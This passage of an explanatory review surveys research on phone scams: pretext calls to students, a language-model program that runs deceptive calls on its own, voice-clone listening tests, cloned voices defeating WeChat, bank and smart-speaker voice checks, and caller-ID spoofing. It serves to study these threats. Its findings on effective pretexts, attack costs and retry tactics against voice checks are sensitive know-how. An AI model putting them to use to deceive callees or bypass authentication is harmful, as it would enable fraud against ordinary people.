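| Licence plate number | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 |

Students mostly gave away information they thought was harmless. Anyone could look up most of their email addresses in the campus directory. The IP address, which identifies a computer on a network, is an odd case because many people don't know what theirs is or why it would matter. One student asked the caller, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" but gave it later in the call.

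The pretext seemed to matter almost as much. Callers from the "registrar" succeeded with 37 of 85 students (44%) and those from "IT" with 18 of 51 (35%), but those from "parking" with only 3 of 50 (6%). Harris and colleagues attribute the gap to the accuracy of targeting, which they define as the share of the people called who are the story's intended audience. That share is close to 100% for the registrar and IT, because nearly every student registers for courses and has a campus computer account. Only 62% of the students who got the parking call owned a car or had the use of one. The rest had no plate number to give and no reason to worry about parking tickets.

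Even among the 31 or so students with cars, though, three successes would be a rate of about 10%, far below the registrar's. This is probably because the parking callers never asked for an email or postal address, the two items students gave most freely. They asked for a plate number, a driver's licence number or a Social Security number, and all three successes were plate numbers. Of these items, the callers for the other offices asked only for the Social Security number. They got it from one of 41 students, and the parking callers got it from none of 17.

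Harris and colleagues tried to adjust for this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. They estimated that the odds of success were three times as high for the registrar as for parking, and four times as high for IT. But only one Social Security number was disclosed, which is almost no basis for such a comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unconvincing story from that of a difficult request. The evidence for the effect of the request itself is much stronger, because the registrar and IT callers each used a single pretext to ask for both email addresses and Social Security numbers.

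The scripts also differed in how much pressure they put on the student. In some, the registrar's caller said that someone had phoned in the student's name and asked to drop all their courses, or the IT caller said that attacks on the university's servers came from addresses the student had used. Three of the registrar's scripts, one for each item, contained no pressure, and the caller simply thanked the student and made the request. Harris and colleagues don't report success rates by kind of pressure, so their results don't show what pressure adds. They have published the recordings along with the script and result of each call, so others could work out the rates, though each would rest on few calls.

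Harris and colleagues expected students to become easier to fool as the warning faded from memory. Callers succeeded with 26 of the 87 students they phoned one to two months after the warning (30%) and with 32 of the 99 they phoned after two to three months (32%). The adjusted odds ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 2.39), so the extra month could have had any effect from halving the odds of success to more than doubling them. The researchers suggest that students may have forgotten most of the warning before the earliest calls. Nobody was called within days of the warning or without having received one, so the experiment can't show whether the warning protected anyone.

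### What 4,100 people said they would do

Heiding and colleagues compared stories on a much larger scale, but without phoning anyone. They wrote five scams: a problem with a MasterCard, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a call involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. They randomly assigned each of 4,100 participants to one of 37 versions, which differed in story, voice and whether the participant got a recording or a transcript. Overall, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would comply.

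The two account scams did about equally badly, whichever company the caller named. Compared with the MasterCard scam, the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation and the grandmother, and 5.33 times as high for the sister. Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't, so this does not mean that 5.33 times as many people complied. The 36.1% who might have helped the sister correspond to odds of 0.56. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of about 0.11 for the MasterCard scam, or roughly 10% of people, so the sister's story persuaded between three and four times as many.

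The researchers made the sister's voice with a cloning tool, but no participant heard a copy of a voice they knew, so the 36.1% doesn't measure how people respond when they recognise a relative. The study also can't isolate the effect of cloning, because the story and the voice changed together. The sister's voice came from one tool, while the card, Gmail and donation scams each used five AI voices. The results for human callers suggest that the story accounted for much of the difference. A human voice asking for a donation got 32.6%, 3.5 percentage points below the cloned sister, and a human voice telling the grandmother story got 24.1%. Sympathy for a cause or a person in trouble seems to have been enough to persuade some people.

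Participants also rated the caller for persuasiveness, trustworthiness, mood and how human the voice sounded. Persuasiveness predicted compliance best, whether or not they believed the voice was human. Heiding and colleagues conclude that what the caller says, and how, matters more than a perfect imitation of human speech. This is plausible, but the same people rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Someone who has just said he would send the money is likely to rate the caller as persuasive, and the four ratings rose and fell together. The result is stronger evidence that a scam can work with a slightly artificial voice than that persuasiveness causes compliance.

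The evidence that people were reacting to the story is firmer. Participants rated AI callers lower on all four qualities when the conversation was a scam than when it was neutral, and the same happened with transcripts. The voices seemed less human when the caller asked for something suspicious. In the team's 12 interviews, several people said that hearing the AI voices had made them warier than reading the same words.

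Survey answers can overstate or understate what people would do on a real call. The comparison between stories may be more reliable than the percentages if people misjudge themselves to a similar degree for each story. But they may misjudge themselves differently for the distress call, which depends most on an emotion that a survey can't reproduce.

### Software that makes the whole call

In the 2024 experiment on automated calls, participants played a company secretary and the caller was a computer program. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that work, breaks down the results by item and by warning. The program transcribed the participant's speech, had GPT-4 Turbo write a reply, and spoke the reply in a synthetic voice. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and participants often waited around two seconds for an answer.

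Each of the 240 participants received three calls, one of them deceptive. In that call the program played the head of a partner company who urgently needed the chief executive's private phone number, an IT specialist who wanted the secretary's password for a compulsory security update, or someone from human resources who wanted the secretary's Social Security number for an audit of staff records. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group more explicit instructions than the last. Within each group, 20 people received each request.

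| Instructions to the participant | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| A video adding that phone scammers had targeted the company | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

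A general warning against unknown callers made almost no difference to how many participants gave out their phone number. When the instructions listed direct phone numbers among the things to protect, disclosure fell from 17 people in 20 to 8. The list also included Social Security numbers, but disclosure of those fell only from 10 people to 8. Participants probably already knew that a Social Security number was sensitive but hadn't thought of a phone number that way. If so, a warning helps most when it names something people would otherwise give away without thinking.

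The warnings came minutes before the calls, unlike those in Harris and colleagues' study, and were part of the role participants were paid to play. Someone told to play a careful secretary may be more careful than the same person at home a month after reading a news story about scams.

In the two experiments, 40 of the 80 secretaries asked for a Social Security number gave it, but only one of the 58 students did. The students were expecting a scam, which must explain part of the gap, but 8 of the 20 secretaries who had watched the video about scammers still gave the number. The larger reason is probably that the secretaries' number was made up. They lost nothing by reading it out, while a student would have been giving a stranger a number that identifies them for life. Role-play may be a fair test of whether software can hold a conversation and make a request sound routine, but it is a poor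 test of how well Dana would guard her own number.

After the calls, the researchers revealed that the caller was a machine and asked when participants had first suspected it. About 82% said immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 124 of the 240 participants gave the information, at least 81 must have suspected a machine early on and given it anyway. Hindsight may have influenced some answers, because participants already knew the caller was a machine when they were asked. The result still fits Heiding and colleagues' finding that people will comply with a voice they think is artificial. That doesn't apply to a family call, though. A company might use an automated caller, so a secretary can suspect one and still think the request is genuine, but Dana can't believe she is talking to her brother if she thinks the caller is a machine.

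Doubt about the request didn't always stop people either. When asked why they had shared or withheld information, 35% chose the answer that they felt "somewhat obliged or interested". One participant worked for an IT company that never gave out its chief executive's direct number, especially to someone who didn't know the executive's name. The participant gave the number to the program anyway and wondered afterwards whether that had been right.

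Successful calls averaged 92 seconds, compared with 109 for all the deceptive calls. In a regression, the odds of success fell by about 2% with each additional second, so they roughly halved with an extra half-minute. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* suggests that a longer conversation gives the target more chances to notice something wrong. That may be true, but resistance could also have made the calls longer, because the program was designed to end the call once it had the information, and people who argued or asked questions kept it talking.

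Age, gender, education and profession had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. But only two of the 240 participants were over 65, so this is weak evidence about older people, the usual targets of the grandparent scam.

### What a call costs

Figueiredo and colleagues' program cost about $0.39 per deceptive call to run, and between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how well the researchers had warned the participants. The fee for synthetic speech made up about 72% of the cost of a call, and an impostor could now avoid most of that fee by running free software on their own computer. These figures leave out the work of building the program, and they count people who gave away invented data as successes.

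Heiding and colleagues estimated profit per hour instead. Only three of the six voice systems they compared would make a profit, and none would make more than $3 an hour. They estimated that building an automated caller would take an engineer 260 hours and cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. To earn that back, the caller would have to run day and night for 226 days with the most profitable system and 655 days with the least profitable of the three.

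A small change in the success rate or the price of generating speech could easily erase margins this thin or increase them several times. Scammers who paid human callers US wages would lose money, but a scam call centre in a poorer country may profit with human callers.

Criminals no longer need to build the software themselves. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026), from a company that sells security training, describes a kit that researchers at the security firm Group-IB found. One of its modules phones victims and has a language model conduct the whole conversation as an invented bank employee named Carolina. A buyer pays for the kit and avoids most of the $16,120. Posing as a stranger is the cheapest way to use such software, because one voice and one script can be reused for every target. An impostor posing as relatives needs a new recording and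 some facts about the family for every few targets, and none of these cost estimates includes that work.

### Asking for money and asking for a number

None of these experiments tested a request for money and a request for an identity number with the same story and voice. Comparing the two requests therefore means combining separate results, and some of the comparison is conjecture.

A caller who wants $15,000 today needs an emergency to explain the hurry. A phone call adds to the pressure because, as Harris and colleagues point out, people in a live conversation feel pressed to respond quickly, without the time to think that an email would give them. But many people have heard about the emergency story. Someone who has seen a news report about scammers cloning a daughter's voice may recognise the pattern as soon as a man takes the phone from a sobbing girl. Dana is unlikely to have seen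 a warning about a call from a brother who is filling in a form.

The stakes would suggest the opposite. Most people feel the loss of $15,000 at once and will pay it only to prevent something worse. The harm from a stolen Social Security number is remote and uncertain, yet students refused to give theirs to almost everyone who asked. They seem to have been following a rule learned over years of warnings rather than weighing the harm. That rule is about strangers. Relatives do sometimes need each other's numbers for tax or hospital forms, so a request in her brother's voice may strike Dana as an exception. Even strangers can sometimes get the number. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes an experiment in which a faked caller ID significantly increased disclosure of it.

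The largest difference may be how much time each request leaves for second thoughts. Paying a large sum usually takes several steps, such as a trip to the bank, and at each one the victim can reconsider or someone else can step in. This is probably why Del Mastro's caller stayed on the line while she dressed and left the house. Nine digits take a few seconds to say, and after that no bank clerk or husband can intervene. A login code is just as quick to read out, and because it expires within minutes, the impostor can use a real deadline to hurry the victim.

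A request for a Social Security number has no such deadline, so Dana can politely put it off. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, 40 participants withheld the secretary's Social Security number: 22 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or a colleague who could help, and 15 refused outright. When the request was for the chief executive's phone number, 9 put the caller off and 20 refused. The caller who wanted the phone number said the matter was urgent, while the one who wanted the Social Security number, from human resources, was calm and spoke of an audit. People may find it easier to postpone a routine request, although the two callers also asked for different information.

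The impostor playing Dana's brother could say that the form is due at five o'clock. The deadline would make it harder for her to put him off, but it would also add some of the urgency that his dull story had avoided, and give her a reason to wonder why a form needs her number so quickly. Without the deadline, Dana can offer to text him the number that evening. Her real brother would lose nothing by waiting, and the text would go to the phone number she has saved for him.

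## A familiar voice as proof

Dana recognises her brother's voice within a word or two, and for most of her life that was enough to know who was calling. A good voice clone can now produce the same recognition, so the value of a familiar voice as proof depends on how often people and machines mistake a clone for the real person. Listening studies test whether a clone sounds human and whether it sounds like a particular person, and accounts of the studies often confuse the two. A clone can sound slightly robotic and still be recognisable as her brother, or sound perfectly human but like some other man of his age.

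### Does it sound like the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked separate groups the two questions. They recorded 220 Americans and cloned every voice with ElevenLabs. In the identity study, 304 people heard pairs of short clips with different words and judged whether the same person had spoken both. The researchers didn't tell them that some clips were synthetic.

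The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, for 83.3% of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and for 11.1% of pairs from two different people whom software had matched because their voices were similar. The clones were therefore much more convincing than a similar-sounding stranger, but a little less convincing than real recordings. While 59% of listeners accepted every genuine pair, 27% accepted every clone they heard.

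Each speaker had recorded all the clips through one web application, probably in one sitting, which makes genuine pairs easy to match. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used harder material, taking excerpts from interviews and podcasts with 100 American public figures and cloning their voices with another commercial service. In each trial, one of 1,290 listeners heard a real reference clip of a speaker and then a second clip.

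| Second clip | Listeners who answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same speaker in a different recording | 69% |
| A clone made from that different recording | 59% |
| A clone of another speaker | 27% |
| Another speaker, real recording | 26% |

The other speakers matched the person in the reference clip in gender, broad age group and accent group. Listeners judged a clone to be a different person 41% of the time. They also rejected 31% of genuine recordings made on another occasion, because people sound different on different days and microphones. Listeners therefore rejected clones only ten percentage points more often than these genuine recordings.

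These figures give a rough measure of how strongly recognising a voice supports the caller's identity. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time for the real speaker, 59% for a clone and 26% for somebody else. That answer was therefore 2.7 times as likely for the real speaker as for another person (0.69 / 0.26), but only 1.2 times as likely for the real speaker as for a clone (0.69 / 0.59). Suppose Dana thinks, before she hears the voice, that the caller has a 1% chance of being an impostor using a clone and is otherwise her brother. The odds are then 99 to 1 that he is her brother. If her ear is no better than these listeners', recognising his voice raises the odds to about 116 to 1, and the chance of an impostor falls from 1% to 0.9%.

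Dana may well do better than these listeners, because most of them didn't know the speakers. In 78% of trials they failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. But the average includes bad clones. For 26% of the 400 clone pairs, most listeners answered "different", and for another 16% the vote was tied. Some of this variation is chance, as only about ten people judged each clone. Still, an impostor who leaves a voicemail can generate several versions and choose the best, so the clone the recipient hears may be better than average.

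### Does it sound human?

In Barrington and colleagues' other study, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they did better with longer clips. But in the identity study, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same person", whether or not one was a clone. A longer call may therefore give Dana more chance to notice something artificial without making the voice seem any less like her brother's.

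Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged clones to be human almost as often as real recordings. Fifty British listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real recordings as human. For another 50 listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither gap was statistically significant. The researchers had cleaned both kinds of audio and removed breaths, clicks and hesitations. Such sounds helped give clones away in Baroudi and colleagues' small listening test, so the clones might have done worse against untouched recordings. A phone line can also remove these sounds, so the cleaned audio is a reasonable stand-in for a call.

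In the same experiments, listeners doubted real voices more when the other clips were clones than when they were generic AI voices, which passed as human less often (41% of the time). Listeners labelled 81% of the 40 real recordings as human when they heard them alongside generic voices, but 62% when they heard them alongside clones. The technology site Notebookcheck describes a similar pattern over time in a study by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. People caught about 72% of fakes in both 2021 and 2026, but they recognised fewer of the real recordings in 2026. If Dana becomes suspicious enough to catch most clones, she will also mistake her brother's real voice for a clone fairly often.

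In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of how well people detect cloned voices. Five found that people were right between 60% and 80% of the time, and six found lower accuracy. The choice of synthesis method alone could change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. In their own experiment, 30 people judged real and cloned newsreaders, sometimes while doing a simple memory task, which did not generally make them less accurate. Someone who answers the phone while cooking may therefore be no easier to fool than someone sitting quietly, although a simple memory task is much less distracting than what sounds like a sobbing relative.

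People seem to rely on the wrong cues when judging whether a voice is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by generic AI voices that imitated nobody. They were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "um" and "uh" into the scripts for both. The two human readers may have sounded stilted reading out scripted hesitations, which would help to explain why listeners did worse than guessing. With so few clips and listeners, the exact percentage means little, but the experiment is good evidence that an "um" no longer shows that a person is speaking.

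Training people to recognize synthetic voices has not yet proved an easy solution. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not help them tell those voices from real ones.

### When a voice passes one test and fails the other

Wang and colleagues tested 30 students and staff aged 18 to 30. Each person heard 100 pairs of clips, each made up of a real recording and a clone. Participants labelled each clip as genuine or synthetic, then said whether the two came from the same speaker. They took 68% of ElevenLabs clones for genuine speech and matched 67% to the right speaker. With the voice-conversion tool FreeVC, they took only 35% of clones for genuine speech but matched 57% to the right speaker, so many of those clones must have sounded like the right person but also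 synthetic.

Unlike Barrington and colleagues' identity group, these listeners knew that they would hear clones, which probably lowered the figures. They even mistook 31% of the genuine recordings for synthetic speech. Listeners who felt surer of their answers were better at spotting synthetic speech, but they were also more likely to wrongly match a clone to the person it imitated. A sample of thirty people is too small to give this much weight, but it is a reason to be wary when a callee is certain that she knows the voice.

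Professionals can also miss the difference between the two questions. For *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) worked with two of the three forensic examiners who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. Such an examiner compares a disputed recording with one known to be of the suspect and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the same person speaks in both recordings than if two different people do. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the speaker is the same. The calculation assumes that a human made the disputed recording.

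One examiner used their usual software and methods on 20 Czech recordings, knowing that some were synthetic. The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Four clones from a 2022 tool all received ratios below 1, and the examiner suspected that each was synthetic. Of four clones made with ElevenLabs in 2024, two received ratios of 32.7 and 14.9, within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner raised no suspicion about either. One of those two had an average pitch of 114 hertz, compared with about 88 for the real speaker.

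The examiners also labelled single sentences as genuine or synthetic, without a reference recording. In Czech, one recognised all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences cloned with ElevenLabs. The other caught all 16 cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. On English recordings by ElevenLabs, the pair still did better than 82 ordinary listeners, scoring 0.79 against 0.48 on a measure that counts both missed fakes and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The examiners made 46 errors across the Czech sentences, none with high certainty, whereas Bhatti and colleagues' listeners were often fairly confident when they were wrong. Two examiners are too few to show how their profession performs, but if specialists with headphones and time have to choose between missing clones and rejecting real people, Dana probably does too.

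### Voices the listener knows

Nearly all these listeners were judging strangers' voices, but Dana has known her brother's voice all her life. People recognise a familiar voice from long-term memory. To match two clips of strangers, they have to compare the sounds, which earlier research summarised by Tang and Groh found to be much less accurate. Dana should therefore have an advantage, but the few tests of whether familiarity helps have had mixed results.

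The best evidence for an advantage is a 2021 survey of 200 Americans by Wenger and colleagues, who played pairs of clips and asked whether the same person had spoken both. The table gives the answers for pairs that matched a real clip with a clone of the same speaker's voice.

| Speaker | "Same person" | "Not sure" | "Different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 17.3% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| Stranger heard beforehand for 30 to 120 seconds | 18.5% | 31.2% | 50.3% |
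| Famous person | 4.1% | 16.0% | 79.9% |

Counting "not sure" as being fooled, the researchers found that clones fooled listeners about 50% of the time for strangers' voices and 20% for famous people's. Up to two minutes of listening beforehand made no difference, but years of hearing someone on television apparently did. Part of the gap may come from general wariness about famous voices. When both clips were genuine, listeners answered "same" for 91% of strangers' pairs and only 76% of famous people's. But wariness alone can hardly explain why listeners rejected famous people's clones 30 points more often, because they rejected only 7% of the genuine famous pairs outright.

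The famous people were Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, whose voices are unusually well known, and the cloning tool was poor by current standards. Listeners in 2021 accepted 17% of strangers' clones outright, while the median listener in Barrington and colleagues' study accepted 83%. The question and the answer options differed, but better cloning probably explains most of the change. Clones of famous people have presumably improved too, so the 80% rejection rate is better evidence that familiarity can help than of how often it helps now. In a similar survey six years earlier, with an older tool, people were right about half the time whether or not they knew the speaker.

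Two other studies found no such benefit. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow, Binder and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice. Of just over 100 participants, who according to Gohsen and colleagues knew the professor's voice, only 37% on average could tell the real voice from the fake. They could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea", so this does not mean that they did worse than a coin toss. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, described preliminary results from 120 people in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research. They recognised about 73% of AI-generated clips of the YouTube presenter Linus Sebastian as AI, but only 63% of those of Donald Trump.

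McVean suggests that when listeners know a person, their opinions and memories distract them from the sound of the voice. One listener decided a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". But with only two speakers, the difference could also mean that Trump's voice is easier to clone.

The studies may disagree partly because their listeners had different tasks. Wenger and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips came from the same person, while listeners in the other two studies judged whether a voice was real. Knowing how Trump talks helps a listener judge whether a clip sounds like him, but it doesn't teach her to recognize the traces that software leaves. If this explanation is right, familiarity would help Dana notice that the caller doesn't sound quite like her brother, but not that the voice is machine-made. The studies also differ in language, cloning tool and speakers,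 so the explanation remains a guess.

Tests with real friends have mostly not measured whether a cloned voice can fool them. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the voice rated the clones lower than the recordings, or at best equal, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. They rated a clone higher the more closely it resembled the person.

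The researchers suggest that cloning software smooths out accents and mannerisms, which strangers may like. A friend could notice their absence. Judging by the ratings, friends often heard a difference, but nobody asked them whether they were hearing their friend. A friend can find a voice a little flat and still have no doubt about who is speaking.

In *A barrier or a booster?* (autumn 2026), a study of emotion in Mandarin, listeners responded faster to fear in AI voices when the voice was a stranger's than when it was familiar. People might therefore take a moment longer to recognise fear in a fake emergency that uses a relative's voice. A pilot study by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (autumn 2026), found that familiarity contributed differently to recognising intonation in real and in synthetic speech.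 These two studies also leave open how often people accept a clone of someone close to them. McVean planned tests with family and friends, which would address this directly.

### From a listening test to a phone call

Even if such tests find that relatives are good at rejecting clones, they may overstate how safe relatives are on the phone, because being asked to judge a voice warns the listener that it could be fake. Wenger and colleagues ran two versions of their survey, one of which mentioned fake speech in its title and instructions. People who saw that version were more sceptical, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the unfamiliar speakers. Dana gets no such warning when her brother calls about a form, and she is thinking about the form rather than his voice.

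When a woman's phone shows her brother's number and the caller greets her as he would, she assumes it is him before she has heard a full sentence. The voice then only has to be consistent with that assumption. A clone can pass this test much more easily than one where she had to pick her brother's voice out of a set of similar voices.

Knowing her brother's voice well may even make Dana easier to fool. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people tend to hear two recordings of one speaker as two different people, but less often when they know the speaker. Dana has heard her brother hoarse, drunk, half asleep and on a bad line, and has learned to recognise him each time. Because she is used to this variation, she can also excuse a flaw in a clone. In a staged interview that Wenger and colleagues ran with a synthetic voice, several participants thought it sounded odd because the speaker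 had a cold.

Dana's knowledge of her brother beyond the sound of his voice could help or hurt her. If the caller complains about their mother's driving just as her brother always does, she has even less reason to doubt the voice, much like McVean's listener who judged the clip by its content. If the caller is unusually polite, she may feel that something is wrong. Neither reaction depends on how well the software copied the voice, and a listening test with neutral sentences can't measure either.

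### How software accepts or rejects a voice

Voice-verification software lacks this background and uses a single number. When a caller claims to be a customer, the software measures the cosine similarity between the caller's embedding and the customer's stored voiceprint, and accepts the caller if the result is above a threshold, such as 0.70.

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers with similar voices, but it also turns away more customers with a cold. To test Resemblyzer, a free recognition program, Wenger and colleagues first ran genuine recordings through it and picked the threshold with the lowest equal error rate, the point at which a system wrongly rejects the right person as often as it wrongly accepts someone else.

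Voice verification works because a person's voice usually matches her own voiceprint better than other people's voices do. But in Clark and colleagues' tests, clones matched the speaker's reference more closely than other genuine recordings of the same speaker did. If a bank raised its match threshold to stop clones this good, it would lock out many real customers before it stopped the clones.

Some systems also choose what the user must say. The Chinese messaging app WeChat has the user read the same eight-digit number at every login. A national bank that Wang and colleagues tested, but did not name, generates a new one each time, so a thief can't play back a recording of an earlier login. Text-to-speech defeats that protection because it can read any number in the customer's voice.

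### Accepted clips and compromised people

Attacks on these systems can be measured by the share of cloned clips accepted or by the share of people compromised within a given number of tries. The second figure is usually much higher, because an attacker needs only one clip to work.

In 2021 experiments, Wenger and colleagues cloned the voices of 14 volunteers, who then tried to log in to their own WeChat accounts with six synthetic clips each. Nine succeeded, though on average only 1.3 of a person's six clips worked. About 62% of cloned commands worked on Amazon's Alexa, including at least two for every volunteer. Some of these commands opened email or asked for a payment.

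Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tools and 18 volunteers. They generated speech with two text-to-speech programs, XTTS and VALL-E X, and played it to the apps through a phone.

| System and cloning tool | Clips accepted | People compromised |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat, XTTS | 30.0% | 57.4% within 10 tries |
| WeChat, VALL-E X | 24.2% | 80.6% within 10 tries |
| National bank, XTTS | 45.4% | 69.5% within 3 tries |
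| National bank, VALL-E X | 31.5% | 66.7% within 3 tries |

Wang and colleagues call 45.37% the bank's "victim compromise" rate in their introduction, but report it in their detailed results as the share of clips accepted. The corresponding rate for victims is 69.45%.

XTTS got more clips past WeChat than VALL-E X did, but compromised fewer people. If every XTTS clip had a 30% chance of passing, ten tries would have succeeded at least once against 97% of the volunteers (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The actual figure was 57%, so the successes must have been concentrated among people whose voices the tool copied well. The bank's results show a smaller gap, with 84% expected from three independent tries and 69% observed. An impostor who fails twice with one person's clone may do better to change tools or recordings than to keep trying.

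WeChat also accepted cloned voices more often when the volunteers had supplied a recording of themselves reading digits instead of ordinary text. The acceptance rate rose from 24% to 36% for XTTS clips and from 17% to 32% for VALL-E X clips. A voicemail greeting that includes a phone number could therefore be more useful to a thief than a longer recording of a speech.

Smart speakers were easier to fool. Wang and colleagues tested an Amazon Echo and Alibaba's TmallGenie with one clip per volunteer for each of three tasks. With clips cloned by XTTS, both devices identified the speaker as the owner and revealed private information every time. The clips also completed a purchase in the voices of all 18 volunteers on the TmallGenie and 15 on the Echo. VALL-E X clips worked nearly as well on the TmallGenie but completed purchases in only 7 volunteers' voices on the Echo.

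The bank and WeChat were harder to fool than recognition software without a company's own safeguards. Three free recognition programs accepted 86% to 97% of cloned clips made with the tool that worked best against each. A commercial service from the Chinese company iFLYTEK accepted 81% of clips from the tool that worked best against it, and ten tries with that tool were enough to impersonate 98.5% of speakers. These tests covered hundreds or thousands of speakers, mostly from public speech collections, whereas the WeChat and bank figures come from 18 young volunteers who recorded themselves under good conditions.

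In 2021, Wenger and colleagues found that clones of women succeeded far more often than clones of men, by 47% to 8% in one of their tests against Microsoft's service. But Wang and colleagues later compared a larger sample of 7,047 speakers and found no significant difference between women and men. Speakers in older age groups were slightly harder to clone than teenagers, by less than six points.

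### The bank's other checks and what has changed since

Wang and colleagues used clones to complete a transfer in the bank's app and a withdrawal at a cash machine. They tested only the voice check, however, and did not try to defeat the other authentication factors the bank asks for. The 69% therefore measures how often a thief would get past the voice check. The share of customers he could rob would be lower, by an amount that depends on the other checks. If one of them is a code sent by text message, an impostor could try to get it from the customer or a relative over the phone, where a cloned voice may help him again.

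Limits on failed attempts give only partial protection. WeChat allowed more than ten tries before it blocked access. The bank was stricter, but three tries were still enough against two-thirds of the volunteers. A stricter limit would also lock out more customers whose own voices fail the check.

Amazon, Alibaba and the bank acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it. Alibaba worked with them on countermeasures, and the bank asked them to delay publication by six months. Wang and colleagues say that HSBC has suspended its Voice ID system but that many other institutions still rely on voice. In the United States, NIST's 2025 rules forbid voice comparison for logging in to government services. There is little public information on how many banks have dropped voiceprints or added a second check.

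Customers may not expect the change. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 2,027 US adults in which people were most confident that banks, insurers and healthcare companies had protected them against voice clones, particularly through voice authentication. Wang and colleagues advise using a voice only alongside other evidence, such as a second factor or a check on the customer's behaviour.

Tang and Groh propose adding a check based on human hearing. They compared 11 speech models with their listeners and found that clones with a high similarity score convinced people less often than real recordings with the same score would have. Software trained on listeners' judgments could therefore flag clones that pass a normal voiceprint check but sound to people like somebody else. It would still let through the clones that fool human listeners, which are the ones an impostor would choose for a call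 to Dana.

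## The displayed phone number as proof

When Dana's phone rings, her brother's name and photo appear on the screen, and she answers expecting his voice. The companies that connected the call may never have checked whether the number belongs to the caller.

### How a number reaches the screen

Phone companies send data with every call, including the caller's number. If a call passes through several companies, each hands the data on to the next. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a decision by the British communications regulator, describes two numbers in this data. Phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call came from, while the callee's phone displays the Presentation Number. The two are usually the same, but modern phone systems let a caller supply a different Presentation Number.

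Callers can have good reasons to display a number other than their own line's. A call centre may show the number of the company it works for, a firm with several offices may want customers to see one number to ring back, and someone calling from home may prefer to show a work number. If carriers refused every number except the line's own, these calls would fail.

The caller is usually another company's customer, so Dana's phone company has no record of them and traditionally displayed whatever number came with the call. That was reasonable when a few large telephone companies ran the network and trusted each other's data. It became a weakness once small internet-based services could place calls and let their customers choose the number that was displayed.

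Dana's phone then looks up the number in her contacts. If it matches her brother's entry, the phone shows the name and picture she saved for him and lists the call with his earlier ones. Because her own phone adds these details, an impostor needs only the number, which her brother's friends and colleagues probably all have.

The displayed number affects whether people answer even when they don't recognise it. In a February 2026 Ofcom survey, 24% of UK phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar UK mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for a number with an unfamiliar foreign code.

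### Ten scam calls at a university

For legal and ethical reasons, experimenters can't easily spoof a real person's number. The main experiment on displayed numbers therefore used the researchers' own numbers and callers who claimed to represent institutions. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Huahong Tu and three colleagues had a computer dial the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University during one week in March 2017. None of them had agreed to take part or been warned.

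The researchers first studied more than 150 real phone scams and identified seven features that varied: the area code, the displayed name, whether the voice was synthetic or human, its gender, its accent, the organisation the caller claimed to represent, and the story. Testing every combination would have taken 384 groups, so they used ten groups of 300 phone numbers and compared groups that differed in one or two features.

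People who answered heard a recorded message. In the standard version, a synthetic male voice with an American accent said that the IRS, the US tax authority, was suing them and told them to press 1 to speak to an agent. The system then asked anyone who pressed 1 for the last four digits of their Social Security number. To protect the participants, it recorded whether they pressed any key but not which one. Another recording explained the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them. The researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they had entered at least one digit and did not then say they were unconvinced.

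| Story and features of the call | "Possibly tricked", out of 300 |
|---|---|
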